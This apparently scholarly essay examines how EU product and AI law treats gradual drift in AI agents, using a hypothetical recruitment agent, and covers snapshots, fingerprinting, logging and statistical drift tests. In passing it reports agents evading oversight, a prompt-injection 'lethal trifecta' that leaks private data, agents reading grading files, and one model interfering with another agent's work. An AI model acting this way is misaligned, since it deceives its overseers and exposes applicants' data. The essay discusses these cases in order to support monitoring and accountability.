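The AI Act takes the idea of substantial modification from older EU product law, which the Blue Guide explains. The guide isn't binding, but authorities rely on it heavily. As Nannini and colleagues summarise its software test, an update creates a new product if all three of these conditions hold:

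1. It modifies the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
3. Someone makes the modified product available on the market or puts it into service.

This test is narrower than the AI Act's in one way. A change that made an agent safer would normally fail the second condition, which has no equivalent in Article 3(23) of the Act.

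Nannini and colleagues argue that the test doesn't suit agents because it presupposes a discrete event, such as a firmware update. An agent's behaviour may instead change gradually as it accumulates memories or finds new ways to use its tools. The behaviour may then differ from what the provider originally assessed, with no particular modification to examine, and it is unclear whether anyone has made the product available again. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules.

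The argument is only partly convincing for high-risk AI. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current deployer and is not made available again. Much gradual change also begins with a decision made on a specific date. The provider can't know on day 60 what the agent's memory will contain on day 75, but it can decide what kinds of entries to allow and test the agent with some bad ones.

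The difficulty remains if the agent later goes beyond what the provider foresaw, because nobody will have made a decision that could trigger a new assessment. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that the Act implicitly assumes a system with clear boundaries at deployment and a fairly stable level of risk.

A series of small updates can have the same effect as one large update. Suppose the agent initially recommends interviews for 40% of applicants with career breaks, and the provider accepts any update that changes this share by less than two percentage points. Ten updates that each lower it by one point would all pass, and the share would fall to 30%. If the provider instead compared each updated version with the one originally assessed, the second update would fail. Schnurr suggests that the Commission could require periodic checks of whether minor updates have added up to a substantial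 modification, though he notes that this would create more work for companies.

### Foreseen adaptation, continued learning and emergent drift

Nannini and colleagues divide changes in an agent's behaviour into three classes. One class, anticipated adaptation, includes choosing a tool from a documented list, using information from earlier in the same session and looking things up in a database. These changes are not substantial modifications if the provider foresaw them, tested them and assessed their risks.

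Continued learning means the agent's weights or decision rules change after sale, for instance because the provider trains the model on conversations with users. Such a change may count as substantial unless the provider covered it in the original assessment.

Emergent drift is the hardest class of change. It includes unexpected ways of combining tools, strategies for avoiding oversight, and memory that gradually changes the agent's behavior across sessions. If the provider can't detect and describe such drift, it can't tell whether the agent is still the system it assessed.

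These classes help decide what to monitor, but they don't settle the legal question. They largely sort changes by how they come about, while Article 3(23) depends on whether the provider foresaw them. If a provider anticipated a persistent memory, limited what it stores and tested the consequences, the resulting changes would resemble the first class more than the third. The classes also leave out deliberate changes by the deployer, such as the employer's decisions on days 30 and 90.

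### Can a provider sell an agent with untraceable drift?

For now, the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't stop a company from selling a high-risk agent with untraceable drift in the EU. Nannini and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that providers could not place such agents on the EU market. They called this "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk", arguing that the Act's essential requirements were already binding. But those requirements were not due to apply until August, and the July amendment has since postponed them.

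The conclusion is much stronger for the period from December 2027, when Article 12 will require high-risk systems to be able to record events that help identify a substantial modification. The provider must also show that the agent is accurate, robust and under effective human oversight, and keep checking this after release. That would be hard if the provider could not tell whether the agent had changed.

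Even then, the rule would not ban agents with memory. The Act requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a provider could reduce the problem by keeping records of the configuration or clearing the memory regularly.

### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can ask the FDA to authorise certain future changes along with the device by submitting a predetermined change control plan. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to do this, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices two years later. An agent's provider could write a similar plan for changes to the agent's tool list.

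| Part of the plan | What the device maker specifies | What an agent's provider could specify |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, such as retraining X-ray software on images from another scanner | Each tool and its version, what the agent may do with it, and which actions need approval |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, and what results that version must achieve | Which recorded tasks it will run again with the new tool, how much the results may differ, and how it will test the new actions |
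| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | What could go wrong when the agent combines tools, for instance by reading private notes and then writing to candidates |

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission to release a change that follows it. If the retrained X-ray software misses its target, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, which require a new submission for significant changes.

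A short list of tools would fit this approach well. The provider of the recruitment agent could assess one email service on day 0, with fixed message types and a limited set of recipients. Connecting that service on day 30 would then be a foreseen change. A clause allowing customers to connect "any suitable tool" should not be enough, because the provider cannot assess tools it doesn't know about. Lawyers could still argue over how specific the list must be.

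Long lists are harder because tools interact. If the provider offers ten optional tools, and each can be off, on with human approval or on without it, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible configurations, even ignoring memory. The provider could realistically test the 20 configurations with one tool on and the 180 with two. For the rest, it would have to rely on judgement or tell customers not to use them.

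The plan would also have to cover changes that suppliers make to the tools. Schnurr gives a similar example from a hospital, where one AI system estimates the risk of an operation and passes its score to others that advise on anaesthesia and watch for complications. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. The other systems may then perform worse, although nobody has changed them, because they now receive scores unlike those they were tested on. An agent's provider could reduce this risk by fixing the version of each tool and testing again before accepting a new one.

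The biggest difference is that the FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan, while the recruitment agent's provider would approve its own. The provider would have an incentive to list as many future changes as possible in the plan, because each foreseen change avoids a later assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and that this choice determines who has to reassess the system later. If authorities accept vague plans, the exemption could cover nearly every change.

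### Who pays when an update makes a product dangerous?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products marketed after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, manufacturers owe compensation for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. For example, suppose a company sells an agent that controls home heating, and an update a year later leaves an elderly customer without heat. If the customer falls ill, the company can't avoid liability by showing that the original version worked.

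A change made by someone else is also within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. According to a recital, merely making it technically possible to connect another product is not consent. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service takes on the manufacturer's liability.

The directive deals with gradual change more directly than the Blue Guide does. Under one of its recitals, if continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the modified product counts as going on the market when the modification actually happens, though a court would still need evidence of when that was.

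The directive will rarely help a rejected job applicant, since it compensates for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. Discrimination and purely financial losses do not qualify on their own. An example from Nannini and colleagues therefore seems mistaken, because it applies the directive to an investment agent that causes a client a purely financial loss by recommending a sale based on old data.

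### The recruitment agent's three changes

The classification depends heavily on what the provider wrote before day 0. The table covers the case where the provider assessed only the agent as first released, and the provider's instructions require a recruiter to send every message and make every decision.

| Test | Day 30: the employer connects email | Day 60: the provider adds memory | Day 90: the employer removes approval of rejections |
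|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial under the AI Act? | Probably | Probably | Almost certainly |
| New product under the Blue Guide test? | Probably, because sending messages is a new function with new risks | Probably, if memory makes unfair or wrong suggestions more likely | Yes, if recruiters had been catching mistakes |
| Who is the provider of the changed agent? | The employer | The software company | The employer |
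| Within the manufacturer's control under the Product Liability Directive? | Only if the software company authorised or consented to the connection | Yes | Only if the software company authorised or consented to the change |

On day 30, the agent can use email to offer interviews without a recruiter's approval, which changes the human oversight that the provider assessed. Schnurr lists added tools among the changes that may affect compliance. The employer could argue that email only delivers what the agent already drafted, and that the agent assesses CVs as it did before. This would be a good argument if the agent only acknowledged applications. If the provider had tested this email service and described it in the instructions, the change would not be substantial.

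Lawyers could disagree more about the memory. The provider might argue that the memory only stores preferences that recruiters would otherwise have to repeat. However, the agent also infers preferences, and a wrong inference can make its suggestions less accurate or less fair. The exemption for systems that continue to learn would not cover adding the memory, because the provider had not planned it at the initial assessment. After a new assessment on day 60, the exemption could cover later entries that stay within limits the provider has set and documented.

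If the entries took the agent outside those limits, it would be unclear who had modified it. The provider designed the memory, the employer turned it on, and the agent wrote the entries based on the recruiters' behaviour. Article 25 assumes that a particular party makes the modification. The provider seems the best candidate because it controls what the memory can store, but the text does not make this clear.

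On day 90, the employer can argue that it changed only how it uses the agent, not the agent itself. That argument is weak if the approval check is part of the agent's software. The employer has a stronger argument if the provider supplied the setting, since this suggests that customers' use of it was allowed and foreseeable. But a setting can exist without anyone having assessed what happens when a customer changes it. Schnurr lists changes to human oversight among the possible triggers, and regards adjustments through a vendor's own interface as a borderline case.

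The employer becomes the provider on day 30, so the software company is legally a third party when it adds memory on day 60. On a literal reading, adding memory makes the software company the provider again, until the employer removes the approval step on day 90 and becomes the provider once more. The companies could avoid much of this switching by agreeing before day 0 on which tools and settings the first assessment will cover.

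An agent already on the market before 2 December 2027 can stay exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. A recital in the original Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an older agent may never have had a conformity assessment, so there may be no record of which changes its provider foresaw. Under a recital to the European Union's 2026 amendment, further copies of an older system can also stay exempt as long as its design "remains unchanged".

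Adding memory in 2028 would therefore probably end the exemption, but changing an existing setting might not. This gives providers a reason to build in email, memory and automatic rejection before the deadline, even if they leave these features switched off.

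## What records would show that an agent has changed, and who holds them?

A provider that wants to prove its agent's design hasn't changed needs a record of the old design to compare with the present one, and so does anyone who suspects a change. The simplest way to detect a change is to compare configurations before looking at behaviour, which takes seconds and doesn't require running the agent. The comparison can show where to look for effects and from what date, but not whether a change affected what the agent does.

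### What a snapshot contains

A snapshot is a copy of the configuration at one moment. For the recruitment agent, it should include:

- the exact model version, because some developers also offer a general name that they later redirect to a newer model;
- the provider's instructions and the employer's additions, word for word, with the version of the harness and settings such as how much randomness the model uses;
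- each tool's version, its description, the arguments it accepts and the address of the server that runs it;
- what the agent may do with each tool, and which actions wait for a person's approval;
- every memory entry, with its date, the recruiter it concerns and the session that produced it.

The entry on permissions should describe what the harness actually enforces, since the name of a setting can mislead, as with OpenCode's planning mode.

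Nannini and colleagues consider the provider's most basic compliance task to be an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Software can list the connected systems, but a person has to fill in the rest. For example, an email tool's settings don't show that the recipients are job applicants.

### How a fingerprint reveals a silent change

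Comparing long texts by eye is slow, so programmers compare fingerprints instead. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, the fingerprint or hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. If $c_k$ is the content of entry $k$ and $H$ is the hash function, the entries that changed between times $s$ and $t$ are

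$$D = \{k : H(c_k^{(s)}) \neq H(c_k^{(t)})\}.$$

Entries that appear in only one of the two snapshots also belong in $D$.

Suppose the supplier of the email tool rewrites the tool's description without telling anyone. At the start of a session, the harness fetches the description, computes its fingerprint and compares it with the one the employer last approved. The fingerprints differ, so the harness can block the tool until somebody has read the new text. This works even if the supplier didn't change the version number.

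A fingerprint doesn't reveal what changed, so the employer should store the description too, as the MCP registry won't have the old one.

Fingerprints also miss changes in what a tool does if its description stays the same. The employer could catch some of these changes by sending the tool the same harmless test request every night and checking the response. If the tool is open-source, the provider can run its own copy of a fixed version, which changes only when the provider updates it, but commercial email services seldom offer that option.

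### The recruitment agent between day 60 and day 90

Suppose the employer saves a snapshot every night. The table compares the snapshots from day 60, just after the memory came into use, and day 90, just after the employer removed the approval step. The details are invented.

| Entry | Day 60 | Day 90 | Where to start testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version A | Version A | – |
| Instructions | Fingerprint 5d0c… | Fingerprint 5d0c… | – |
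| Applicant database tool | Version 5.2, fingerprint 91be… | Version 5.2, fingerprint 91be… | – |
| Email tool | Version 2.1, fingerprint 7c1e… | Version 2.1, fingerprint b902… | Who receives each message, and what it contains |
| Rejections | A recruiter approves each one | No approval | Borderline CVs, and the rejection emails |
| Memory | Empty | 380 entries about 12 recruiters | The same CVs with each recruiter's memory and with none |

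The employer made the change to rejections itself and expected the memory to fill up. It did not expect the change to the email tool, whose description changed while its version number stayed the same. The stored descriptions show that the tool used to send only the agent's message but now adds the earlier messages in the thread unless told otherwise. If a recruiter and a manager had discussed a candidate in that thread, the candidate could receive their discussion.

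The nightly snapshots show that the new description first appeared on day 74, so the employer has about 16 days of emails to check. With only the snapshots from days 60 and 90, it would have to check 30 days' worth. If the supplier had introduced the new default on day 70 and withdrawn it on day 80, those two snapshots would match and the employer would not know about the change. Checking the fingerprint at the start of every session catches most changes that the snapshots miss.

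In ordinary software, programmers can often work out which tests depend on the part that changed and repeat only those. Doing the same for an agent is less safe, because a new description of the email tool could in principle affect how the agent ranks CVs. The last column of the table is therefore only a starting point, and the employer should also run a small fixed set of CVs after any change.

### What a comparison can miss

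The length of a change is a poor guide to its effect. In Kanchi's experiment, changing a few lines of text took Claude Sonnet 4.5 from never interfering with another agent's work to always doing so. But 380 new memory entries may have no effect if the harness rarely selects them.

Tools can also combine to give an agent an ability that no single tool provides. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and the ability to send information out. An outsider can hide an instruction in the text and may get the agent to send the private data. The recruitment agent meets the first two conditions on day 0, since it reads the applicant database and CVs that strangers wrote, and the email tool adds the third on day 30. The comparison would show only a new email tool, which looks harmless on its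 own.

Mirto and colleagues make this point more generally. Classical testing is based on the assumption that evidence about the components, together with tests of a limited set of interactions, is enough to judge the whole, but an agent's failures often arise from how its planning, memory, tools and users work together. A provider can reduce the problem by labelling each tool with what it reads, whether it brings in outside text and whether it can send data out, and then checking the labels of the whole configuration. The labels can be wrong, however. For example, a search tool may be labelled as only bringing information in, even though it sends information out if the agent types a candidate's medical history into the query.

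Free-text memory is the hardest part to compare. Its fingerprint changes every time the agent adds an entry, so the employer learns only that the agent has been working. Searching the text helps a little, but a search for "career break" would find "dislikes career breaks" and miss "wants people with a steady work history", which could have the same effect on applicants. The provider could use another language model to sort the entries by meaning, though that model would also make mistakes.

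Restricting what the memory can contain is more reliable. If the agent could store only whether a recruiter considers location, skills, seniority, workplace type and visa sponsorship essential, flexible or irrelevant, anyone could compare two memories in a minute. But the agent would lose any useful preference that doesn't fit those five fields.

### Logs of what the agent does

Snapshots show what the agent could do, and logs show what it did. To run a task again later, the provider needs a log of each step that contains:

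1. the text the model received, including the memory entries the harness selected;
2. the model's reply and any request for a tool;
3. the result of the permission check, and who approved the action if a person did;
4. the tool's full response, because the database may look different by the time of the replay;
5. anything the agent wrote to its memory;
6. the fingerprint of the configuration in force.

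The last item avoids the gap that makes American insurance claims a poor way to trace faulty implants. The third shows under whose authority the system acted, which Wee (2026), in *Trust by design*, considers a central question for agents.

Storage is manageable if the harness saves only what each step adds. In a task with ten steps that each add 2,000 words, saving the full text after each step stores 110,000 words, while saving only the additions stores 20,000.

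Even a careful log of this kind has gaps, because the harness records only what passes through it. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a helper script. The agent's own log contains one command, so if the script reads the user's secret keys and uploads them, the log shows neither the files nor the destination.

AgentSpy, the system they built, observes the agent from outside. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual computer and records every program the agent starts, every file it opens and every host it contacts, including those that its scripts use. It then summarises each run as a count of these commands, files and hosts. The researchers tested it on 77 tasks with three models, running each task three times. They looked at the tasks where all three runs had passed the usual tests of the final result:

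| What the agent did | Share of these tasks |
|---|---|
| Carried out activities unrelated to the task | 18% |
| Reached the result without the developers' guidance | 17% |
| Read the files used for grading | 7% |

So a correct result can hide a lot of behaviour that an employer would want to know about. In a separate security test, AgentSpy's general rules detected four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. Monitoring did not significantly slow the agent.

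It is less clear how well AgentSpy would detect drift. In 92.2% of comparisons, summaries of repeated runs of one task were more similar to each other than summaries in a set that included a run of a different task. That is encouraging, but the relevant test would compare runs of the same task before and after a configuration change, which usually differ far less than runs of two different tasks.

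AgentSpy would also miss the recruitment agent's most worrying failure, a growing bias against career breaks. The agent opens the same CV and writes to the same database whether it recommends an interview or a rejection, so the bias would not show up in the list of files and hosts. The email service runs on its supplier's computers, so AgentSpy would record the connection to it but nothing the service did afterwards.

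Logs are also only useful if people trust them, and the company that keeps a log may be the one with something to hide. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes an open-source log that the vendor of an agent runs but can't edit without the customer being able to notice. It relies on a chain of fingerprints. If $r_i$ is the $i$-th record, its fingerprint is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i),$$

where $\|$ means joining the two texts. Each fingerprint depends on all the earlier records. If the customer keeps a copy of $h_{200}$ and the vendor later alters record 50, recomputing the chain gives a different $h_{200}$. The customer has to keep that copy somewhere the vendor can't reach, since otherwise the vendor could rebuild the whole chain. Nor can the chain show that record 50 was true or complete when the vendor's software wrote it.

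TRACE, an open standard from the Linux Foundation, addresses part of that weakness. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it provides hardware-attested evidence about running agents. In this kind of scheme, a chip signs a statement about which software is running, so the vendor can't easily substitute another program without the record showing it.

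### Logging under the AI Act

From December 2027, Article 12 will require high-risk systems such as the recruitment agent to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include events that help identify risks or a substantial modification, and events that support monitoring. A configuration change is clearly one of these events. But the article specifies what the logs must contain only for certain biometric systems, so it is unclear whether the recruitment agent must record tool descriptions or memory entries.

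Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, most of its logs will be there. The email company has this duty only if it is itself a provider or deployer.

Six months of logs covers the 90 days of the example but may miss slower changes. An auditor who arrived a year after release might find no logs from day 0, so the provider needs to store the baseline separately. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, and it must describe relevant changes they make to the system. The employer made the changes on days 30 and 90, so they could be missing from the provider's documentation, unless the employer has become the provider and writes its own.

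Nannini and colleagues list two draft standards that are supposed to supply the missing detail: prEN ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight under Articles 12 to 14. In early 2026, prEN 18229-1 was still a confidential working draft, and the European standards bodies aimed to finish their work on the Act in the last quarter of that year. If the final text requires logs of individual tool calls but not of tool descriptions, a provider could comply and still be unable to explain what happened on day 74.

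Tools also lack a common log format. Duraphe points out in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that MCP has no built-in standard for tracing or logging. MCP's July 2026 release let companies control centrally which agents may use which systems. A company can therefore look up its agents' access in one place, but it may have to combine logs in several formats to find out what an agent did with that access.

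### Who sees what

For the recruitment agent, each company typically holds a different part of the record. Contracts can affect what each one keeps. For instance, a model developer may have promised to delete its customers' data quickly.

| Company | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model version, the text sent to the model and the replies | What the tools did, what recruiters decided, and often what the agent is for |
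| Provider | Its instructions, the harness, the tool list and, if it hosts the agent, the memory and logs | Changes inside the tools, and what happened to the candidates |
| Deployer | Its own settings, recruiters' decisions, candidates' complaints and who was hired | The full text the model reads, and the provider's own instructions |
| Tool supplier | Requests to its tool, and changes to its own code | The CV, the reason for the request, and the agent's other tools |

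Suppose applicants with career breaks are rejected more often after day 60. The employer has records of the rejections but may not see the agent's full memory, which is held by the provider, who doesn't know whom the employer rejected. The model developer can confirm that the model stayed the same. Showing that the memory caused the rejections requires data from at least two of them, and none has a reason to investigate until one of them notices a pattern.

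*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST also known as AI 800-4, suggests that this kind of fragmentation is a familiar problem. The report draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants. One workshop was for 33 experts from federal agencies, another was for 26 outside experts, and the third, much larger, was for members of NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' comments into types of monitoring and types of obstacle.

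Participants reported difficulty logging systems whose parts run in different places. Papers in the review describe similar problems, and one adds that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of several agents at the same instant. For the recruitment agent, the provider's and the email company's logs may therefore show events in different orders unless both logs use the same identifier for each request.

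Participants also described what they called "information asymmetry in monitoring". They couldn't see what outside applications did with their data, and they didn't know what information companies should pass up or down the supply chain. According to a paper that Rao and colleagues cite, model developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors this and shares what it finds. Some employees also use AI through personal accounts, which leaves their employer with no record. Workshop participants raised questions about who should do the monitoring but didn't reach agreement.

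This is good evidence that practitioners run into these problems, but it doesn't show how often. The two smaller workshops were by invitation, and people who attend a workshop on monitoring probably care more about it than most. Relatively few comments and papers concerned infrastructure, the category that includes fragmented logs. The workshops also took place before most of the agents and tools discussed here existed, though there is little sign that sharing logs has become easy since.

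### The duty to agree on information and access

Article 25(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as amended in 2026, addresses part of this problem through contracts. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies it with an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act, "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art".

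The article doesn't cover snapshots or notice of changes, so the parties have to decide what to include. A useful agreement with the email company would require it to announce changes in advance, keep old versions available for a while, supply the text of earlier descriptions, and keep its logs for as long as the provider keeps its own. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which would help small providers with little bargaining power.

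The amendment also makes breaches of this duty punishable by fines, but apparently only for "providers and operators". The Act defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, which leaves out a company that only supplies an email tool. If this reading is right, a provider without an agreement risks a fine even if the supplier refused to sign one, and the supplier faces no fine for refusing.

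Suppliers that make tools publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt. This is reasonable because volunteers who publish a free calendar tool could hardly negotiate with every company that uses it, and might stop publishing if they had to. The provider also loses less by having no agreement than it would with a commercial tool, because it can read the code, store a copy and decide when to update. However, it has no promise that the volunteers will warn it when they discover a fault. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, so a provider that builds on a freely available model still needs an agreement with the model's developer.

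### The privacy objection to extensive logs

Complete logs of the recruitment agent would contain CVs, emails and private notes about candidates, and would show how every recruiter works, hour by hour. If the provider, the employer and the email company each kept a copy for years, attackers could steal the data from any of the three, and the employer could use the logs to watch its staff.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) in February 2026, sets out how organisations should manage the risks of using agents with personal data. It doesn't judge particular products. According to Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, it calls for collecting as little data as possible, limiting memory and logs, replacing names in records with codes, and setting fixed retention periods. A summary by the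 law firm Pearl Cohen adds that agents' memory should have separate compartments and strict time limits. The guidance is not itself law, but the AEPD enforces data protection law in Spain, so employers there have good reason to follow it.

The same guidance also gives employers reason to keep some records. Iglesias, in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, notes that the organisation in charge of the data must document how they flow between systems. Osborne Clarke, in *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026), interprets the guidance to mean that adding an agent will often change data processing enough to require a new compliance assessment. An employer can hardly document these flows or reassess compliance without recording which tools its agent has. A snapshot normally contains no information about candidates outside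 the agent's memory, so the privacy objection applies mainly to copies of the memory and to logs of actions.

One way for the provider to collect less personal data is to write fictional CVs and run them through the agent regularly. It can keep the results indefinitely because they describe no real people. Pearl Cohen lists "golden testing", repeated tests against known good answers, among the measures the AEPD recommends. But fictional CVs may be tidier than real ones, and may omit the kinds of application the agent has trouble with.

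Even if codes replace the names in the real logs, timestamps and details of an agent's activities can identify a person, according to a warning cited by Rao and colleagues. The codes can also hide evidence. If the agent treated applicants with foreign names worse, rerunning their CVs with "Candidate 417" in place of a name would not reveal the problem. The provider could substitute invented names of similar origin, but someone would have to guess the origin of each real name.

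Retention limits interfere less with monitoring. The AI Act's six-month minimum gives companies a legal reason to keep logs for that long, and data protection law requires them to justify keeping personal data any longer. After six months, the employer could delete the full logs and keep the snapshots, the results on fictional CVs and monthly totals. It could then no longer rerun old cases, which matters if a rejected candidate sues after a year, but it could keep the logs of disputed cases for longer.

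The employer could also do the comparison itself and report only the totals, much as hospitals and insurers do in the FDA's Sentinel network. The provider would send every employer the same program, which would count rejections by group and by configuration. For some data, this may be the only lawful way. The European Union's amendment allows providers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect bias. Among other conditions, no other party may receive or access the data, so an employer relying on this rule could not send the provider its applicants' ethnicity.

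Totals work best for large employers. If only three people with career breaks apply in a month, the total might identify them, and it is too small to show whether the agent has changed. The provider could add up totals from many employers, but each employer's agent has its own memory from day 60, so a serious problem at one employer could be hidden in the combined total.

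## How can drift be told apart from ordinary variation?

Suppose 2,000 people apply to the employer each month, and reviewers find that the recruitment agent wrongly rejected 20 of them in one month and 31 in the next. The agent may have changed, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in about one comparison in eight. The applicants may also have differed between the two months. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift as an open challenge in monitoring, and existing methods need far more data than two monthly totals.

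### Drift as a difference between two distributions

For any one CV, the agent takes each possible action with some probability, and drift is a lasting change in these probabilities. Let $D(x)$ be the share of tasks of type $x$ in a fixed mix, and let $p_t(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ on such a task at time $t$. The size of the drift between times $s$ and $t$ is then

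$$\Delta_D(s,t) = \sum_x D(x)\,\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\,p_t(a \mid x) - p_s(a \mid x)\,\right|.$$

$\Delta_D$ is 0 if the agent acts with the same probabilities as before on every task, and 1 if its old and new behaviour never overlap. The employer can only estimate these probabilities from runs, and two sets of runs will differ a little even when $\Delta_D$ is 0.

The definition uses the same mix of tasks at both times, but the mix in live work keeps changing. Let $D_t$ be the mix at time $t$, $p_t(x)$ the rate of wrongful rejections among applicants of type $x$, and $r_t$ the overall rate. Then

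$$r_t - r_s = \underbrace{\sum_x D_s(x)\,[p_t(x)-p_s(x)]}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\sum_x [D_t(x)-D_s(x)]\,p_t(x)}_{\text{changed mix}}.$$

Suppose the agent wrongly rejects 0.5% of applicants with conventional careers and 5.5% of those changing profession. If career changers make up 10% of applicants, the overall rate of wrongful rejection is 1%. If the employer then advertises a post that raises their share to 30%, the overall rate becomes 2%, although the agent treats both groups as it did before.

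The employer can correct for this by calculating the rate for each group separately and weighting the groups by their shares on day 0. In the example, the corrected rate stays at 1%. The correction works only for characteristics that somebody recorded. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) similarly separates changes in what users ask from changes in the model, its tools or the rules it follows.

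*RADE* (2026) uses a simpler statistic, the share of requests on which two versions of a system choose different outcomes, such as answering or passing the request to a person. This helps find the requests worth inspecting. But the formula uses only one outcome from each version per request, and an unchanged agent that suggests an interview in 80% of runs and asks for more information in the rest will choose different outcomes in $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of pairs of runs. The employer would first have to measure how often the day 0 agent's outcomes differ between runs of the same request. As *RADE* points out, the statistic also misses changes in the content of an answer, so it would not register a rejection email that began to disclose other candidates' names.

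### Repeating the same test tasks

The most direct way to keep the mix constant is to use the same tasks each time:

1. Before release, the provider collects a set of CVs and asks experts to agree on the right decision for each.
2. It runs the assessed configuration on the set and counts the wrongful rejections.
3. After a change, it runs the new configuration on the same CVs.
4. A two-sample test calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least this large if both versions had the same rate. The provider treats a probability below 5% as evidence of drift.

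The number of runs depends on how small a change the provider wants to find. To detect a rise from $p_1 = 1\%$ to $p_2 = 2\%$, each version needs

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.0295}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

cases. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that an unchanged agent causes a false alarm in 5% of comparisons. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that the test detects a real doubling four times out of five. A rise from 1% to 5% would need only about 280 cases per version.

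Live cases would not be enough here, because each configuration needs 2,300 cases and the employer receives only about 2,000 applications in the 30 days between changes to the agent. Test runs are faster but cost money. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so the 4,600 runs in one comparison would cost $23,000 to $69,000. The paper's own 7,605 trials cost only $227 in total because each was very short.

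The provider can save money by testing the agent on CVs where its decision varies between runs. If the agent wrongly rejects 20% of a borderline set on day 0, about 80 runs per version are enough to detect a rise to 40%. However, this doesn't measure the rate among ordinary applicants. Repeating a few CVs many times has a similar limit. Running each of 50 CVs 46 times gives 2,300 runs, but the conclusion applies only to those 50 CVs.

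An agent may have changed even if a test finds no significant difference, because the test may have had too few runs to detect the change. Bhardwaj therefore adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. If it succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. The same 90% success rate over 200 runs would just pass.

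He also tested two ways to reduce the number of runs needed. The first checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough, which took 22 runs instead of 100. The second condenses each run into a "fingerprint" of features such as its length and the structure of its steps, then compares the fingerprints of two versions. He reports that comparing fingerprints detected behavioural changes 86% of the time, while comparing pass rates detected none.

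Neither result shows that the method would catch an agent getting worse. Every agent in this comparison passed every task, and Bhardwaj had not yet deliberately damaged any of them. Stopping early is easiest when an agent never fails, and without known changes there is no way to tell correct detections from false alarms. (Elsewhere the paper gives 79% instead of 86%.)

Researchers had earlier developed two-sample tests for commercial language models, which companies can alter without telling their customers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared output from nine hosting companies with output from the original versions of four Llama models. Some hosted versions differed more from the original than an entirely different model would have. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) found that simple features of word choice and style were enough to tell models apart. *Token-Efficient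 Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to make such checks use few enough tokens to be repeated often, and includes changes to a model's standing instructions among the changes to detect.

These tests examine what a model writes, so they could miss a change in an agent that keeps its style but starts rejecting different people. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) also warns that a positive result may come from changes unrelated to the behaviour of interest. For agents, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) concludes that no comprehensive framework yet handles random variation across prompts, models, tools, memory and surroundings together.

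### Watching live work with a cumulative-sum chart

A two-sample test compares two fixed batches, but the employer also wants to know during ordinary work when something has gone wrong. Xie describes the general approach, in which each completed case yields a score and the distribution of scores changes at an unknown moment. The monitor raises an alarm when a running statistic crosses a threshold.

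The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, is a standard example. It starts at $S_0 = 0$, and after case $t$ its value is

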